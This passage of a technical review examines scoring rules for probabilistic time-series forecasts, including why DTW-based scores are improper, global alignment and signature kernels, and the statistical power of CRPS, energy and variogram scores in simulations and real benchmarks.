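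A real forecast can rarely be compared with more than one true future. *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting* (2020), which uses best-of-N with step-by-step errors, notes that when only one future is known, the metric doesn't penalise predictions that all stay close to it. The paper therefore also reports how far apart the predictions are. This distance shows whether an ensemble is diverse, but not whether it has the right amount of diversity.

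### Why subtracting the spread does not repair it

The obvious repair is to subtract half the average distance between two draws from the forecast, as CRPS and the energy score do:

S(P, y) = E[DTW(X, y)] − ½ E[DTW(X, X′)].

This fails, and three short paths are enough to show it. With absolute costs, let

x = (0, 1, 1), y = (0, 0, 1), z = (0, 0, 2).

Then DTW(x, y) = 0, because x is y with the rise one step earlier. DTW(y, z) = 1, because y and z differ by 1 at the last step. DTW(x, z) = 2, because each 1 in x must match a 0 or a 2.

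Suppose y is certain to happen. The true forecast gives y probability 1 and scores 0. Another forecast gives x probability 2/3, z probability 1/3 and y probability 0. Its distance term is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Two independent draws from it differ with probability 4/9, and are then 2 apart, so the spread term is ½ × 4/9 × 2 = 4/9. The score is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9, which is better than the true forecast's 0. Raising the probability of x to 3/4 improves the score further, to −1/8.

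The forecaster gains because DTW violates the triangle inequality here. The distance between x and z is 2, while their distances from y add up to only 0 + 1. The forecast therefore gets a large credit for spread while staying close to the outcome. More exactly, a mixture of two paths can beat a forecast that is certain of a third path when the square root of DTW violates the triangle inequality, as it does here because √2 is more than 0 + √1.

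The correction works if and only if DTW is conditionally negative definite, which means that for any set of paths and any weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to zero, the sum of aᵢaⱼ DTW(i, j) over all pairs is never positive. This is because the expected excess of a forecast's score over the truth's is minus half such a sum, with the weights equal to the forecast probabilities minus the true ones. In the example, the weights are 2/3 for x, 1/3 for z and −1 for y, so the sum is 2/9 and the expected excess is −1/9.

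*On Recursive Edit Distance Kernels with Application to Time Series Classification* (Marteau and Gibet, 2010) gives another counterexample, using the sequences (0, 1), (0, 1, 2) and the two longer versions of (0, 1, 2) from above. It also shows that restoring the triangle inequality isn't enough, because two related measures, time warp edit distance and edit distance with real penalty, satisfy the inequality but still fail the condition on sets of ten short sequences.

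How often dynamic time warping violates the triangle inequality depends on the data. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) tested random triples of series. Among random walks, 20% of triples violated the inequality with absolute costs and 15% with squared costs, but no white-noise triples did. The paper also cites an earlier search of about 15 million triples of voice recordings that found no violations. Finding none in one kind of data is weak reassurance for forecasters, since simulated paths often wander slowly, as random walks do. Even if a triple satisfies the inequality, there may still be a failure involving more paths.

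### Bands and path-length normalisation

The most common remedy for excessive warping is a window, or band, which allows step i of one path to match step j of the other only if they are at most r steps apart. Sakoe and Chiba used a window of six frames, enough for timing differences of 108 milliseconds. They also limited the slope of the warping path, so that a short sound in one recording couldn't match a long stretch of the other. They found that too tight a limit stops the alignment from working, while too loose a limit makes different words look alike. A later variant allows only moves of (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), which caps stretching at a factor of two.

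A band creates a sharp boundary between timing errors that add nothing to DTW and timing errors that are penalised in full. With r = 1, an isolated spike one step late has a DTW of 0, while a spike two steps late has a DTW of 2, the same as one fifty steps late. The averaged score is still improper with a band, because averaging still favours one best path. The energy-style correction doesn't make the score proper either. Every alignment in the example with x, y and z needs a shift of only one step, so the corrected score is still −1/9 with r = 1. With r = 0, DTW is the ordinary step-by-step error and the corrected score is the sum of the CRPS values at the separate steps, which is proper.

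Evaluators also divide DTW by a length, so that long paths don't automatically have larger values. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) divides by the number of steps in the trajectory, while Viswanath and colleagues divide by the number of pairs in the warping path. Dividing by path length can favor badly timed forecasts, because a warped path has more pairs. For the earlier observed path (0, 3, 1, 0), the forecast (0, 0, 3, 0), with its peak one step late, has a cost of 1 over five pairs, or 0.20. The forecast (0, 3, 2, 0) has the right peak at the right time and a cost of 1 over four pairs, or 0.25. The late forecast scores better, although its step-by-step error is five times as large. Dividing by a fixed number of steps avoids this problem, but it can't change the ranking of forecasts of the same length, so it can't make an improper average proper.

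### Reading the warping path

The warping path contains the timing information that the DTW cost leaves out. The temporal distortion index measures how far the path strays from the diagonal, where each step is matched to the same time in the other series. In Le Guen and Thome's version, each matched pair (i, j) adds a penalty that usually grows with (i − j)², and the user can penalize late predictions more than early ones. In the four-step example, the matched pairs have offsets 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the index is 3. Le Guen and Thome train forecasting models on a loss that combines this index with a smoothed DTW, so it covers both timing and shape. The smoothed DTW can be negative and isn't always lowest when the two series are identical.

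*Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast* (2020) evaluates forecasts of Dst, an index of geomagnetic storm strength, by the percentage of the warping path at each time shift instead of by the DTW distance. A forecast issued at time t for time t + p can match only observations between t and t + p. If most of the path is at a shift of p, the model is mostly repeating the latest observation, a failure that a low DTW distance hides.

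The best warping path may not be unique. For the seven-step paths with spikes at steps 3 and 5, many warping paths have a total distance of zero. One of them has a temporal distortion index of 14 and another has 22, so the index depends on how the program breaks ties. On noisy data, the path can also follow accidental matches. Pratapneni, Yuan and Tsai (2026), in *Estimating the Reliability of Dynamic Time Warping Alignments Using Circumstantial Evidence*, point out that DTW doesn't indicate how reliable its path is. For example, it aligns two recordings of a piano piece even where the performers play different cadenzas. To test a path, Pratapneni, Yuan and Tsai realign short sections of it with free start and end points and check whether the path stays the same. On altered recordings of Chopin mazurkas, this separated reliable from unreliable stretches with an area under the ROC curve of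 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Averaging the temporal distortion index over an ensemble gives an improper score for the same reason that averaging DTW does. If the peak comes at step 4, 5 or 6 with equal chance, the average squared difference in peak time is 4/3 for sample paths from the true distribution and 2/3 for a forecaster who always predicts step 5. The index is best used to describe the timing error in a particular path.

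### Global alignment kernels

A kernel is a measure of similarity between two objects, and a positive definite kernel always leads to a proper score. For a kernel K, the score is

S(P, y) = K(y, y) − 2 E[K(X, y)] + E[K(X, X′)],

which is a squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, as *Proper Scoring Rules, Gradients, Divergences, and Entropies for Paths and Time Series* (2021) sets out. Being a squared distance, it can never be negative, so nothing like the −1/9 above can occur.

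DTW doesn't lead directly to such a kernel because it keeps only the best alignment. Cuturi, Vert and colleagues (2006), in *A kernel for time series based on global alignments*, add up all of them instead. For each warping path, they multiply the local similarities k(xᵢ, yⱼ) of its matched pairs, and then they sum the products over all warping paths. The recursion is the DTW recursion with the minimum replaced by a sum and the addition of costs by multiplication:

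M(i, j) = k(xᵢ, yⱼ) × [M(i−1, j) + M(i−1, j−1) + M(i, j−1)].

The recursion starts with M(0, 0) = 1 and zeros in the rest of row 0 and column 0, and it takes as long to compute as DTW. Cuturi and colleagues prove that the resulting kernel is positive definite if k and k/(1 + k) both are. For example, k = h/(1 − h) with h = ½ exp(−|xᵢ − yⱼ|) meets this condition.

With this k, the true forecast of y in the three-path example still scores 0, but the mixture of x and z now scores 3.7. A forecast of x alone scores 5.0, even though the DTW distance between x and y is 0. The kernel is sensitive to timing because two paths that need warping have fewer good alignments than two identical paths.

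The main practical problem is scale. With the same k, a flat ten-step path has a similarity of about 1.5 million with itself and about 0.0003 with a flat path one unit higher. A path's similarity to nearly any other path is then negligible compared with its similarity to itself, so the score barely distinguishes small errors from large ones. Cuturi and colleagues had this problem when recognising spoken letters, and solved it by taking the logarithm of the kernel. Their error rate was 5.4%, against 11.5% for an earlier kernel based on DTW. But the logarithm of the kernel is not guaranteed to be positive definite, so the score is no longer guaranteed to be proper. For forecasts, a k that decreases more gradually with distance is safer, though it also makes the score less sensitive to the size of errors.

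### Proper scores for peak height and peak time

The simplest remedy is to choose the features of the path that matter and apply a proper score to each. Pic and colleagues' result on features, introduced above for totals and maxima, also covers the time of the peak. The evaluator finds the step at which each sample path peaks and applies CRPS to the resulting ensemble of peak times. Peak height gets a separate CRPS.

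In the example with the spike at step 3 or step 5, a forecaster who knows the step has a peak-time CRPS of 0, and one who gives each step a 50% chance scores 0.5. A forecaster who always says step 3, or always says step 4, averages 1. All of these forecasts have the right height, so only their timing scores differ. Peak-time CRPS also gives partial credit without a double penalty, since a confident forecast scores 1 if it is one step late and 50 if it is fifty steps late.

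Each feature needs a proper score. Pic and colleagues give the example of a method weather forecasters use to compare the structure, amplitude and location of storms. Its ensemble version isn't proper because it takes the ensemble mean and then applies error measures for which the mean isn't the best answer.

The approach works well only if the feature is clearly defined. The running example has no real event, so the time of the maximum over 100 steps is mostly noise. If a path has two peaks of nearly equal height, a tiny change can move the peak time from the first to the second. An alternative is to score the maximum, or the share of steps above a threshold, within short windows. A peak that comes one step late then doesn't affect the score if it stays in the same window, but with separate windows, a one-step error across a boundary still affects the scores of both. Pic and colleagues describe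 work that repeats this scoring with windows of different sizes to find the scale at which forecasts become useful.

Separate scores for height and time also do not measure any dependence between them. Suppose later peaks are usually higher, as they might be when a flood collects rain for longer. A forecast that gets the distributions of height and time right but treats them as independent still gets the best possible expected score on both. The energy score, applied to height and time jointly, would penalise this error, but the two have different units, so the evaluator must first decide how many hours of delay are as bad as a metre of water.

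## Synthetic experiments in which the true distribution is known

Even under a strictly proper score, a wrong forecast can get a better average than the true one over a limited number of outcomes. Researchers use simulation to measure how often this happens. They choose a distribution to serve as the truth, draw outcomes from it, and score both the true forecast and a copy with one deliberate error, such as a shifted mean, too little spread or a missing correlation. They repeat this many times and count how often the true forecast ranks first. They can't run this experiment directly on real data because they don't know the true distribution.

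### How many outcomes a score needs

Let D be the wrong forecast's score minus the true forecast's score on one occasion, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Over n independent outcomes, the average of D has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. The truth therefore has the better average with a probability of about Φ(√n μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of N(0,1). Evaluators usually want more than a better average. They want a difference so large that it would occur at most 5% of the time if the two forecasts were equally good. The chance of finding one is the score's power, and a power of 80% takes about

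n = 6.2 (σ/μ)²

outcomes.

Suppose the true distribution is N(0,1) and the forecast is N(δ,1). For an outcome y, the forecast's NLL minus the truth's is D = δ²/2 − δy, which has mean δ²/2 and standard deviation δ. Detecting the bias with 80% power in a one-sided 5% test therefore takes about 25/δ² independent outcomes, or about 275 when δ = 0.3. With only 30, the biased forecast has the better average score about one time in five, even though NLL is strictly proper and both densities are exact. If the forecast is an ensemble, randomly sampling its paths adds further noise.

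### Relative change and statistical power

Pinson and Tastu call a score's ability to give clearly different values to forecasts of different quality its discrimination ability. Their formal definition requires the better forecast to score lower on every possible observation. No score can meet this requirement for two forecasts that could both produce the same observation, because each would have to score lower than the other on that observation if it were the true distribution.

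They measured the relative change in the energy score, simulating 1,000 outcomes from a pair of normal variables and drawing 1,000 samples from each forecast. They also derived a formula for the 7% increase mentioned earlier, which occurs when a forecaster treats two perfectly correlated variables as independent. The increase approaches a limit just below 15% as the number of variables grows. Less extreme errors raise the score much less. If the true correlation is 0.8, forecasting 0.4 raises it by less than 2%. The score also rises more steeply when the forecast correlation is too high than when it is too low, so a forecaster who is unsure of the correlation has little incentive to move the forecast away from zero.

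The running example supports Ziel and Berk's objection that relative change doesn't measure a score's power to discriminate between forecasts. For two neighbouring steps, the independent forecast's expected NLL is 41% higher than the correct one's. Converting the quantity from kilometres to metres reduces that increase to 5%, but the number of outcomes needed to tell the forecasts apart stays the same.

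Their simulations show the same thing with real differences between scores. Besides the established scores, they tested one that scores each forecast's copula, to give dependence more weight, and multiplies the result by CRPS. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, the energy score rose by about 5% and the copula-based score by about 12%. But the energy score had the larger Diebold–Mariano statistic (the average score difference divided by its standard error), so it separated the forecasts more reliably.

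In a second experiment, Ziel and Berk gave each wrong forecast the same expected NLL, to make the errors equally serious. The errors were shifted means, a variance about half or 2.6 times the true one, and a correlation of 0 or 0.89 instead of the true 0.71. With 256 outcomes, the average statistic ranged across the errors from about 3 to 8 for the energy score and from 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal data. For the variogram score, it ranged from 3 to 9 on errors in variance and correlation, but the score couldn't detect a shift common to both variables.

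Ziel and Berk are right about the measure, but their experiments had far more data than most evaluations. The test statistic grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, so an average of 3 with 256 outcomes falls to about 1 with 30, well below the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level. The energy score can therefore detect a wrong correlation in two dimensions with many outcomes but miss it in a typical benchmark.

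### The exponent in the variogram score

*Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, by Scheuerer and Hamill, introduced the variogram score with a simulation study, which Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. The true distributions were normal or Poisson, with 5 or 15 dimensions. The study compared the energy score, the Dawid–Sebastiani score and three variogram scores, and only the variogram score with exponent p = 0.5 ranked the forecasts without problems.

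To get more realistic distributions, Alexander and colleagues fitted eight statistical models to daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from 1991 to 2018, with eight series in each dataset. Each model in turn served as the truth and generated next-day values, while the others served as wrong forecasts. They repeated this every quarter over many years. Their measures included an error rate and relative changes in the score. Overall, the variogram score with p = 0.5 did better than the energy score and the variogram scores with p = 1 and p = 2.

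The formula for n may explain why a small exponent is a safe choice. A forecast of two steps of a path can treat them as independent when their true correlation is 0.9, or make the opposite error and give them a correlation of 0.9 when they are independent. The table shows roughly how many outcomes each score needs for 80% power in each case, using exact forecast distributions rather than ensembles.

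| Score | Forecast omits the correlation | Forecast invents the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 8 | 22 |
| Variogram, p = 0.5 | 8 | 24 |
| Variogram, p = 1 | 4 | 31 |
| Variogram, p = 2 | 1 | 62 |

The smallest entries are rough because the formula relies on a normal approximation. If the forecast omits a real correlation, a large exponent helps, because the forecast predicts large differences between the steps and the observed ones are consistently small. If the forecast includes a correlation that doesn't exist, the observed differences are large and variable, and squaring them adds noise. An exponent of 0.5 does almost as well as NLL in both cases. Evaluators seldom know in advance which error to expect, so avoiding the worst case matters more than the extra power of p = 2 when the correlation is omitted.

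### Regions of reliability

Marcotte and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments. They varied the number of values in each forecast, d (for a set of time series, the number of series times the number of steps), and the number of samples in the ensemble, m, and calculated each score's power from n = 30 outcomes. A score's region of reliability is the set of combinations of d, n and m at which its power reaches a chosen level, such as 80%.

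Some of the 19 test cases had errors in the mean, spread or skewness of individual values, some had missing or invented correlations, and in two the forecast had one peak too many or too few. Marcotte and colleagues adjusted the size of each error until NLL, computed from the exact densities, had a power of 80%, which makes the cases equally hard for NLL. If only one value in the forecast has the wrong spread, 30 outcomes give NLL this power only when that value's standard deviation is at least about 1.7 times the true one, or less than half of it.

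The table gives the power of four other scores in selected cases. Each figure is the best result over all ensemble sizes, averaged over forecasts with 16 to 4,096 values. A score with no sensitivity would have a power of 0.05, the false-alarm rate.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wrong for one value | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
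| Mean wrong for all values | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Spread too small for all values | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Skewness missing | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Correlation among all values missing | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Correlation within pairs missing | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| One of two peaks missing | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

CRPS and the energy score detect errors in the mean, where the variogram score is weak. The variogram score is better at detecting errors in spread, which supports reporting the three together. All four scores are poor at detecting forecasts that have the right mean and covariance but the wrong shape. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is best at detecting errors in correlation, partly because the simulated data are normal, as its formula assumes.

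Ensemble size affects how well CRPS and the energy score detect even a simple error such as a wrong mean. Both matched NLL when d was at most 32 and the ensemble had at least 1,024 samples. When the ensemble had fewer samples than the forecast had values, their power fell below 20%, and they would have needed about 300 outcomes to match NLL. For missing correlations, the energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes.

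The results on correlation look worse than they are because of how the errors were scaled. NLL can easily detect even a weak correlation among thousands of values, so the scaling shrinks the missing correlation from 0.21 for 16 values to 0.0012 for 4,096. Few users would mind a forecast that omits a correlation that small. Marcotte and colleagues also varied the correlation for 16 values and found that the power of every score except CRPS approached 100% as it grew. The Dawid–Sebastiani and variogram scores did so at weaker correlations than the energy score. The comparison also favors NLL by using exact densities, which are rarely available with simulators.

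For a more realistic true distribution, Marcotte and colleagues then fitted TACTiS, a forecasting model that represents dependence with a copula, to solar power data and treated its forecast of 9,864 values as the truth. In their example, removing all correlations cost a plant operator 2.3% of profit, and adding 0.05 to every value cost 5.1%. CRPS had a power of 0.05 on the missing correlations and about 1 on the added constant, while the variogram score had the opposite pattern. The energy score detected the missing correlations but had a power of at most 0.19 on the constant. On air pollution and electricity data, its power to detect missing correlations fell to about 0.35. These power estimates are somewhat optimistic because the team used the same samples as outcomes and as forecasts. For a third error, multiplying every value by 1.05, the powers are 0.75 to 0.85 in the main text but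 0.30 to 0.37 in the appendix.

The paper's main warning is that common benchmarks use too few outcomes to detect errors reliably. Many studies test forecasts of thousands of values on five to seven outcomes, with 100 to 1,000 samples. By the formula above, if NLL detects an error 80% of the time with 30 outcomes, it detects that error only about a third of the time with seven. The electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, but studies typically evaluate forecasts from only seven of them. Marcotte and colleagues recommend many more outcomes and larger ensembles, though increasing the ensemble size helps only up to a limit. They also advise evaluators to look up a score's power against the errors that would hurt their application, and to add calibration checks and plots of the correlations.

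### CRPS-Sum and the exchange-rate test

Many benchmarks with several series report CRPS-Sum, which David Salinas and colleagues proposed in 2019. At each time step, the evaluator adds up the series in every sample path and in the observation, then applies CRPS to the totals. CRPS-Sum is proper but not strictly proper, and it ignores dependence through time because it treats each step separately.

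*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) tested CRPS-Sum on pairs of normal variables with different true and forecast correlations. CRPS-Sum responded strongly to a wrong correlation when the true one was negative and hardly at all when it was positive, while the energy score responded similarly in both cases. CRPS-Sum behaves this way because the sum of two series with variance 1 and correlation ρ has variance 2(1 + ρ). If the true correlation is −0.8, a forecast of independence makes the standard deviation of the sum 2.2 times too large, which raises the expected CRPS-Sum by 23%. If the true correlation is 0.8, the same forecast makes the standard deviation only 25% too small, and the score rises by 1.8%. Ziel and Berk's objection applies to these percentages, but CRPS-Sum has another problem that doesn't depend on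 them. If two series always cancel exactly, their sum is zero, so a forecast that both stay at zero gets a perfect score however much they vary.

Koochali and colleagues also compared GP-Copula, a trained neural forecaster, with two trivial forecasts of eight daily exchange rates. The first used the average of the eight currencies' latest rates for every currency, with a little random noise added. The second used each currency's latest rate, also with noise.

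| Forecast | CRPS-Sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Average of latest rates | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Each currency's latest rate | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The forecast that uses the average makes no sense for any single currency, and its CRPS is 48 times GP-Copula's. But the eight averages add up to the sum of the eight rates, so its forecast of the total is sensible and it scores better than the trained model on CRPS-Sum. This is a serious flaw in CRPS-Sum as a main score, and reporting the ordinary CRPS beside it would expose the problem.

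The forecast centred on each currency's own latest rate beats GP-Copula on all three scores, so CRPS-Sum isn't misleading in this case. It is hard to predict daily exchange rates better than by repeating the latest value, and the trained model failed to do so. The paper also describes both trivial forecasts as random noise, which is a little unfair because the noise is tiny and centred on recent data.

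### Signature-kernel scores

*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026) replaces the distance between paths with a kernel that depends on the order of events. The kernel uses the signature of a path, a sequence of integrals that summarises how the path moves. The first terms are the total changes in each series, and later terms depend on the order of the changes. For example, if x rises from 0 to 1 and then y does the same, the integral of x with respect to y is 1. If y rises first, the integral is 0, although the total changes are the same. The signature kernel multiplies the matching terms of two paths' signatures and adds up the products. The score then has the form given earlier for global alignment kernels, and it is strictly proper if the kernel distinguishes all distributions over paths.

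The signature alone doesn't depend on how fast a path is traversed, so it would ignore timing much as DTW does. Adding time as an extra series restores this information.

Redhead and colleagues tested the score on several series generated from a Gaussian process (a random process whose values are jointly normal), with correlations across time and between series. They compared the true forecast with three corrupted ones. The table gives each score as a multiple of the true forecast's score, with the standard deviation over five random seeds.

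| Score | True forecast | No correlation over time | No correlation between series | Random jumps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 2.07 ± 0.05 |
| Energy score | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 2.93 ± 0.08 |
| Signature kernel | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 1.06 ± 0.06 | 1.08 ± 0.05 | 1.88 ± 0.13 |
| Censored signature kernel | 1.00 ± 0.23 | 1.21 ± 0.19 | 1.26 ± 0.19 | 5.36 ± 1.89 |

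The censored version focuses on unusual paths by replacing ordinary paths in both the forecast and the data with the average training path. It measures little about performance in ordinary conditions, so Redhead and colleagues recommend using it with an uncensored score.

The paper concludes that the signature scores detect missing correlations that the standard scores miss. The averages point that way, but the increases of 6% and 8% for the plain signature kernel are only one to two standard deviations, and the censored version's larger increases are also noisier. By the criterion of power, this is weak evidence. The paper also states that CRPS and the energy score reward the forecast without time correlation, but its table shows a tie. Its description suggests that the energy score was computed across the series at each step and then averaged. If so, the tie is unsurprising, because that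 version ignores time dependence. An energy score over whole paths is strictly proper and would be a fairer comparison.

The new score also takes more computation. Each kernel value requires solving a partial differential equation numerically, which can overflow on real data, so Redhead and colleagues rescale the paths and use 64-bit arithmetic. They also chose the underlying kernel partly because an alternative was insensitive to correlation, so the score's performance depends on settings that the evaluator must choose. Their GPU software processes batches of 64 sequences in about 1.2 milliseconds per sequence, compared with about 4 for an existing library. However, it needs nearly 5 gigabytes of memory, compared with less than 0.1 for the existing library, and it is almost four times slower when it handles one sequence at a time.

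### Errors that occur together

In all the simulations above, the true forecast is one of the competitors. In practice, all the forecasts being compared are wrong, and a score with high power to identify the true forecast may still rank two wrong ones in an order that doesn't suit the user. The simulated outcomes are also usually independent, while real forecasts often overlap in time and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

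Real forecasts seldom have only one error. A simulator with the wrong dynamics usually also has the wrong spread, correlation and tails. Alexander and colleagues came closest to this situation, because each of their wrong forecasts was a different model rather than a corrupted copy of the truth. But the truth was always one of their eight models, and no real market follows any of them exactly.

A score can detect two errors separately but miss them when they occur together, because their effects on the score can cancel. For two neighbouring steps of the running example, omitting the correlation raises the expected variogram score with p = 1 ninefold. Keeping the correlation but cutting the variance at each step from 1 to 0.1 raises it by about 80%. A forecast with both errors has the same expected score as the true distribution, as shown earlier. A benchmark that tested the two errors only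 separately would find that the variogram score detects both, and would miss this cancellation.

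## Comparisons of trained models on real series

On real data, researchers can score the same trained models in several ways and check whether the rankings agree, though they can't count how often a score ranks the true distribution first. Where the rankings disagree, a controlled change to the forecasts can show why. Some researchers have also trained models on these measures, which shows what a model learns from each.

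### Series with many exact zeros

Many real series repeat one exact value. Daily rainfall and monthly orders for a particular spare part, for example, are mostly zero. Xu compared seven models on six datasets of this kind. One was a flow model, a network that turns random noise into a sample path by moving it along a learned velocity field. Its forecast distribution is continuous, so it never gives a positive probability to exactly zero. Xu therefore counted its values below a threshold, chosen on validation data, as zeros.

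The other six models explicitly determine when zeros occur. The best of them was an autoregressive hurdle model, in which a classifier gives the probability that the next value is zero. The model uses that probability to draw a zero or non-zero value, and the draw affects the prediction for the following step.

Besides CRPS, Xu measured the lengths of runs of consecutive zeros, such as dry spells. The zero-run error in the table is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of run lengths in the sample paths and in the data, which is the average number of time steps by which run lengths would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The "shuffled" column gives the flow's error after Xu shuffled its sample values among paths at each time step.

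| Dataset | CRPS, flow | CRPS, hurdle | Zero-run error, flow | Zero-run error, flow shuffled | Zero-run error, hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3.03 | 4.01 | 0.33 | 1.12 | 0.31 |
| Solar | 5.50 | 20.4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| Uber | 3.10 | 8.79 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Rideshare | 3.11 | 2.27 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 0.13 |
| Weather | 1.81 | 1.76 | 0.52 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| Car parts | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

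CRPS and zero-run error rank the flow and the hurdle model in the same order on four of the six datasets. The flow is better on both measures on solar, and the hurdle model is better on both on rideshare, weather and car parts. On rideshare, the hurdle model's zero-run error is 153 times smaller than the flow's. On rain and Uber, the flow has the better CRPS but the hurdle model has the smaller zero-run error. The flow's CRPS on rain, solar and Uber is the best of all seven models. On rain, the two models' zero-run errors differ by 0.02, while the flow's error has a standard deviation of 0.11 across training runs. A simple Markov chain fitted to each series has a lower zero-run error on rain than either model, at 0.22.

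The clear reversal is on Uber, where the flow's CRPS is about a third of the hurdle model's but its zero-run error is three times as large. The hurdle model has the lowest zero-run error of the seven models there but ranks fifth on CRPS.

Another of Xu's models keeps the flow's positive amounts but replaces its pattern of zeros with randomly drawn run lengths. This raised CRPS from 3.10 to 7.00 on Uber and from 5.50 to 24.3 on solar, so much of the flow's advantage in CRPS seems to come from predicting when the zeros fall. The zero-run error doesn't measure this timing, because a run of the right length counts the same even if it comes at the wrong time.

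Shuffling leaves CRPS unchanged, as shown earlier, so any change in the zero-run error comes from how the flow connects its values into paths. The error grew 3.4-fold on rain, 2.6-fold on weather, 1.5-fold on Uber, 1.3-fold on solar and by 6% on rideshare. On car parts it fell by about a fifth, so random connections between steps produced better runs of zeros than the flow's learned connections. The results for Uber and solar are weak evidence because the increases are at most about one standard deviation of the flow's error between training runs. With three training runs instead of five, Xu had found that shuffling helped on Uber.

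On rideshare, the flow's runs of zeros average 5.8 steps, against 26.7 in the data, and are equally inaccurate with or without the learned connections. This control doesn't show that connections are unimportant on this dataset, since the hurdle model reproduces the runs almost exactly.

The ranking also depended on which part of the data Xu scored. Benchmarks usually score the last steps of each series. In the rideshare data, 47% of all values are zeros, but only 5% of the values in those final windows are. The hurdle model drifted when scored on those windows, and Xu first presented this as a warning about models that run on their own output. Xu then held out whole series, which raised the share of zeros in the scored windows to 59%, and the hurdle model won by a wide margin.

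Even two measures of the pattern of zeros can rank models differently. On zero-run error, the hurdle model's average rank over the six datasets is 1.3 and the flow's is 3.2. On the autocorrelation of the zeros, which measures how strongly a zero at one step predicts zeros at later steps, the flow is slightly better, with an average rank of 2.0 against 2.2.

### Joining marginal forecasts into paths

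Xu removed dependence from a model that had learned it. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, added dependence to the forecasts of three time-series foundation models that output only quantiles for each step and each series, by joining these marginals into paths. They tested this on 14 forecasting tasks, each with several related series.

For each step and series, they turned the quantiles into a fixed set of 100 values. Every method received the same values and differed only in how it assigned them to paths. The baseline assigned them at random, which made the steps independent. The temporal version used a Gaussian copula in which steps h apart have correlation ρ^h, as in the running example, and estimated ρ from the history before the forecast.

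| Score | Independent steps | Temporal dependence added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 9.250 | 9.164 | −0.9% |
| Variogram score between time steps | 216.0 | 194.2 | −10% |
| CRPS of the overall mean | 0.229 | 0.199 | −13% |
| CRPS of the overall maximum | 1.643 | 1.335 | −19% |

The marginals are identical in both columns, so the differences come from dependence alone. Choi and colleagues also drew 100 paths directly from the copula. The marginal distributions then agree in theory, but the sampled values differ by chance. The energy score fell from 9.291 to 9.200 and the CRPS of the maximum from 1.666 to 1.327, almost the same changes as before. CRPS averaged over individual values differed by less than 0.02%, so chance differences in the marginals can't explain the gain.

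Adding dependence improved forecasts of the highest value over the forecast period by a fifth, which the energy score alone might not reveal. The energy score changed little, but it improved on all 14 tasks, so the change is not noise. This fits Ziel and Berk's argument that a small percentage change can still be reliable, and supports Pinson and Tastu's concern that the percentage poorly reflects how serious the error is. Adding dependence between series likewise improved the variogram score between series by 8% but the energy score by less than 0.1%.

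Independent sampling is a weak baseline, though. With ten paths per forecast, it did worse on the temporal variogram score than a single line through the medians on six of the 14 tasks, even though that line has no spread. Paths with temporal dependence beat the median line on every task.

Choi and colleagues measured the percentage improvement in the temporal variogram score within each task, then averaged across tasks. The improvement was 21.5% with ρ estimated from the data, 20.3% with ρ set to 0.9 everywhere, and 7.3% with ρ set to 0.5. The first two results were not distinguishable. The benchmark is therefore convincing evidence against assuming independence, but much weaker evidence about which form of dependence is right.

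Adding dependence can also make a forecast worse. On a task with daily air-quality data, adding dependence across both time and series nearly doubled the CRPS of the overall mean, though it improved the CRPS of the maximum by 28% and the energy score by 0.5%. The task contains only three forecasts, so the result may be due to chance, but it shows that two methods can rank in opposite orders depending on which summary of the same paths is scored.

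### One-step scores against 100-step rollouts

Brunzema and colleagues trained the same network with six objectives on recordings of a balancing robot. This is the comparison mentioned earlier for its reversal between one step and 100 steps. Three of the objectives use teacher forcing, and the other three run the model freely during training and score it along its own rollout. The table gives median scores, and its last three columns are for free-running forecasts 100 steps long.

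| Training objective | One-step NLL | One-step CRPS | Final error | DTW | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, single steps | −8.27 | 0.328 | 0.371 | 2.19 | 1.91 |
| NLL, teacher-forced segments | −8.30 | 0.340 | 0.403 | 2.23 | 5.18 |
| CRPS, teacher-forced segments | −10.68 | 0.248 | 0.200 | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| NLL of a mixture of rollouts | −8.25 | 0.352 | 0.026 | 0.087 | 0.24 |
| NLL, free-running | −8.01 | 0.363 | 0.031 | 0.089 | 0.22 |
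| CRPS, free-running | −0.66 | 0.411 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.16 |

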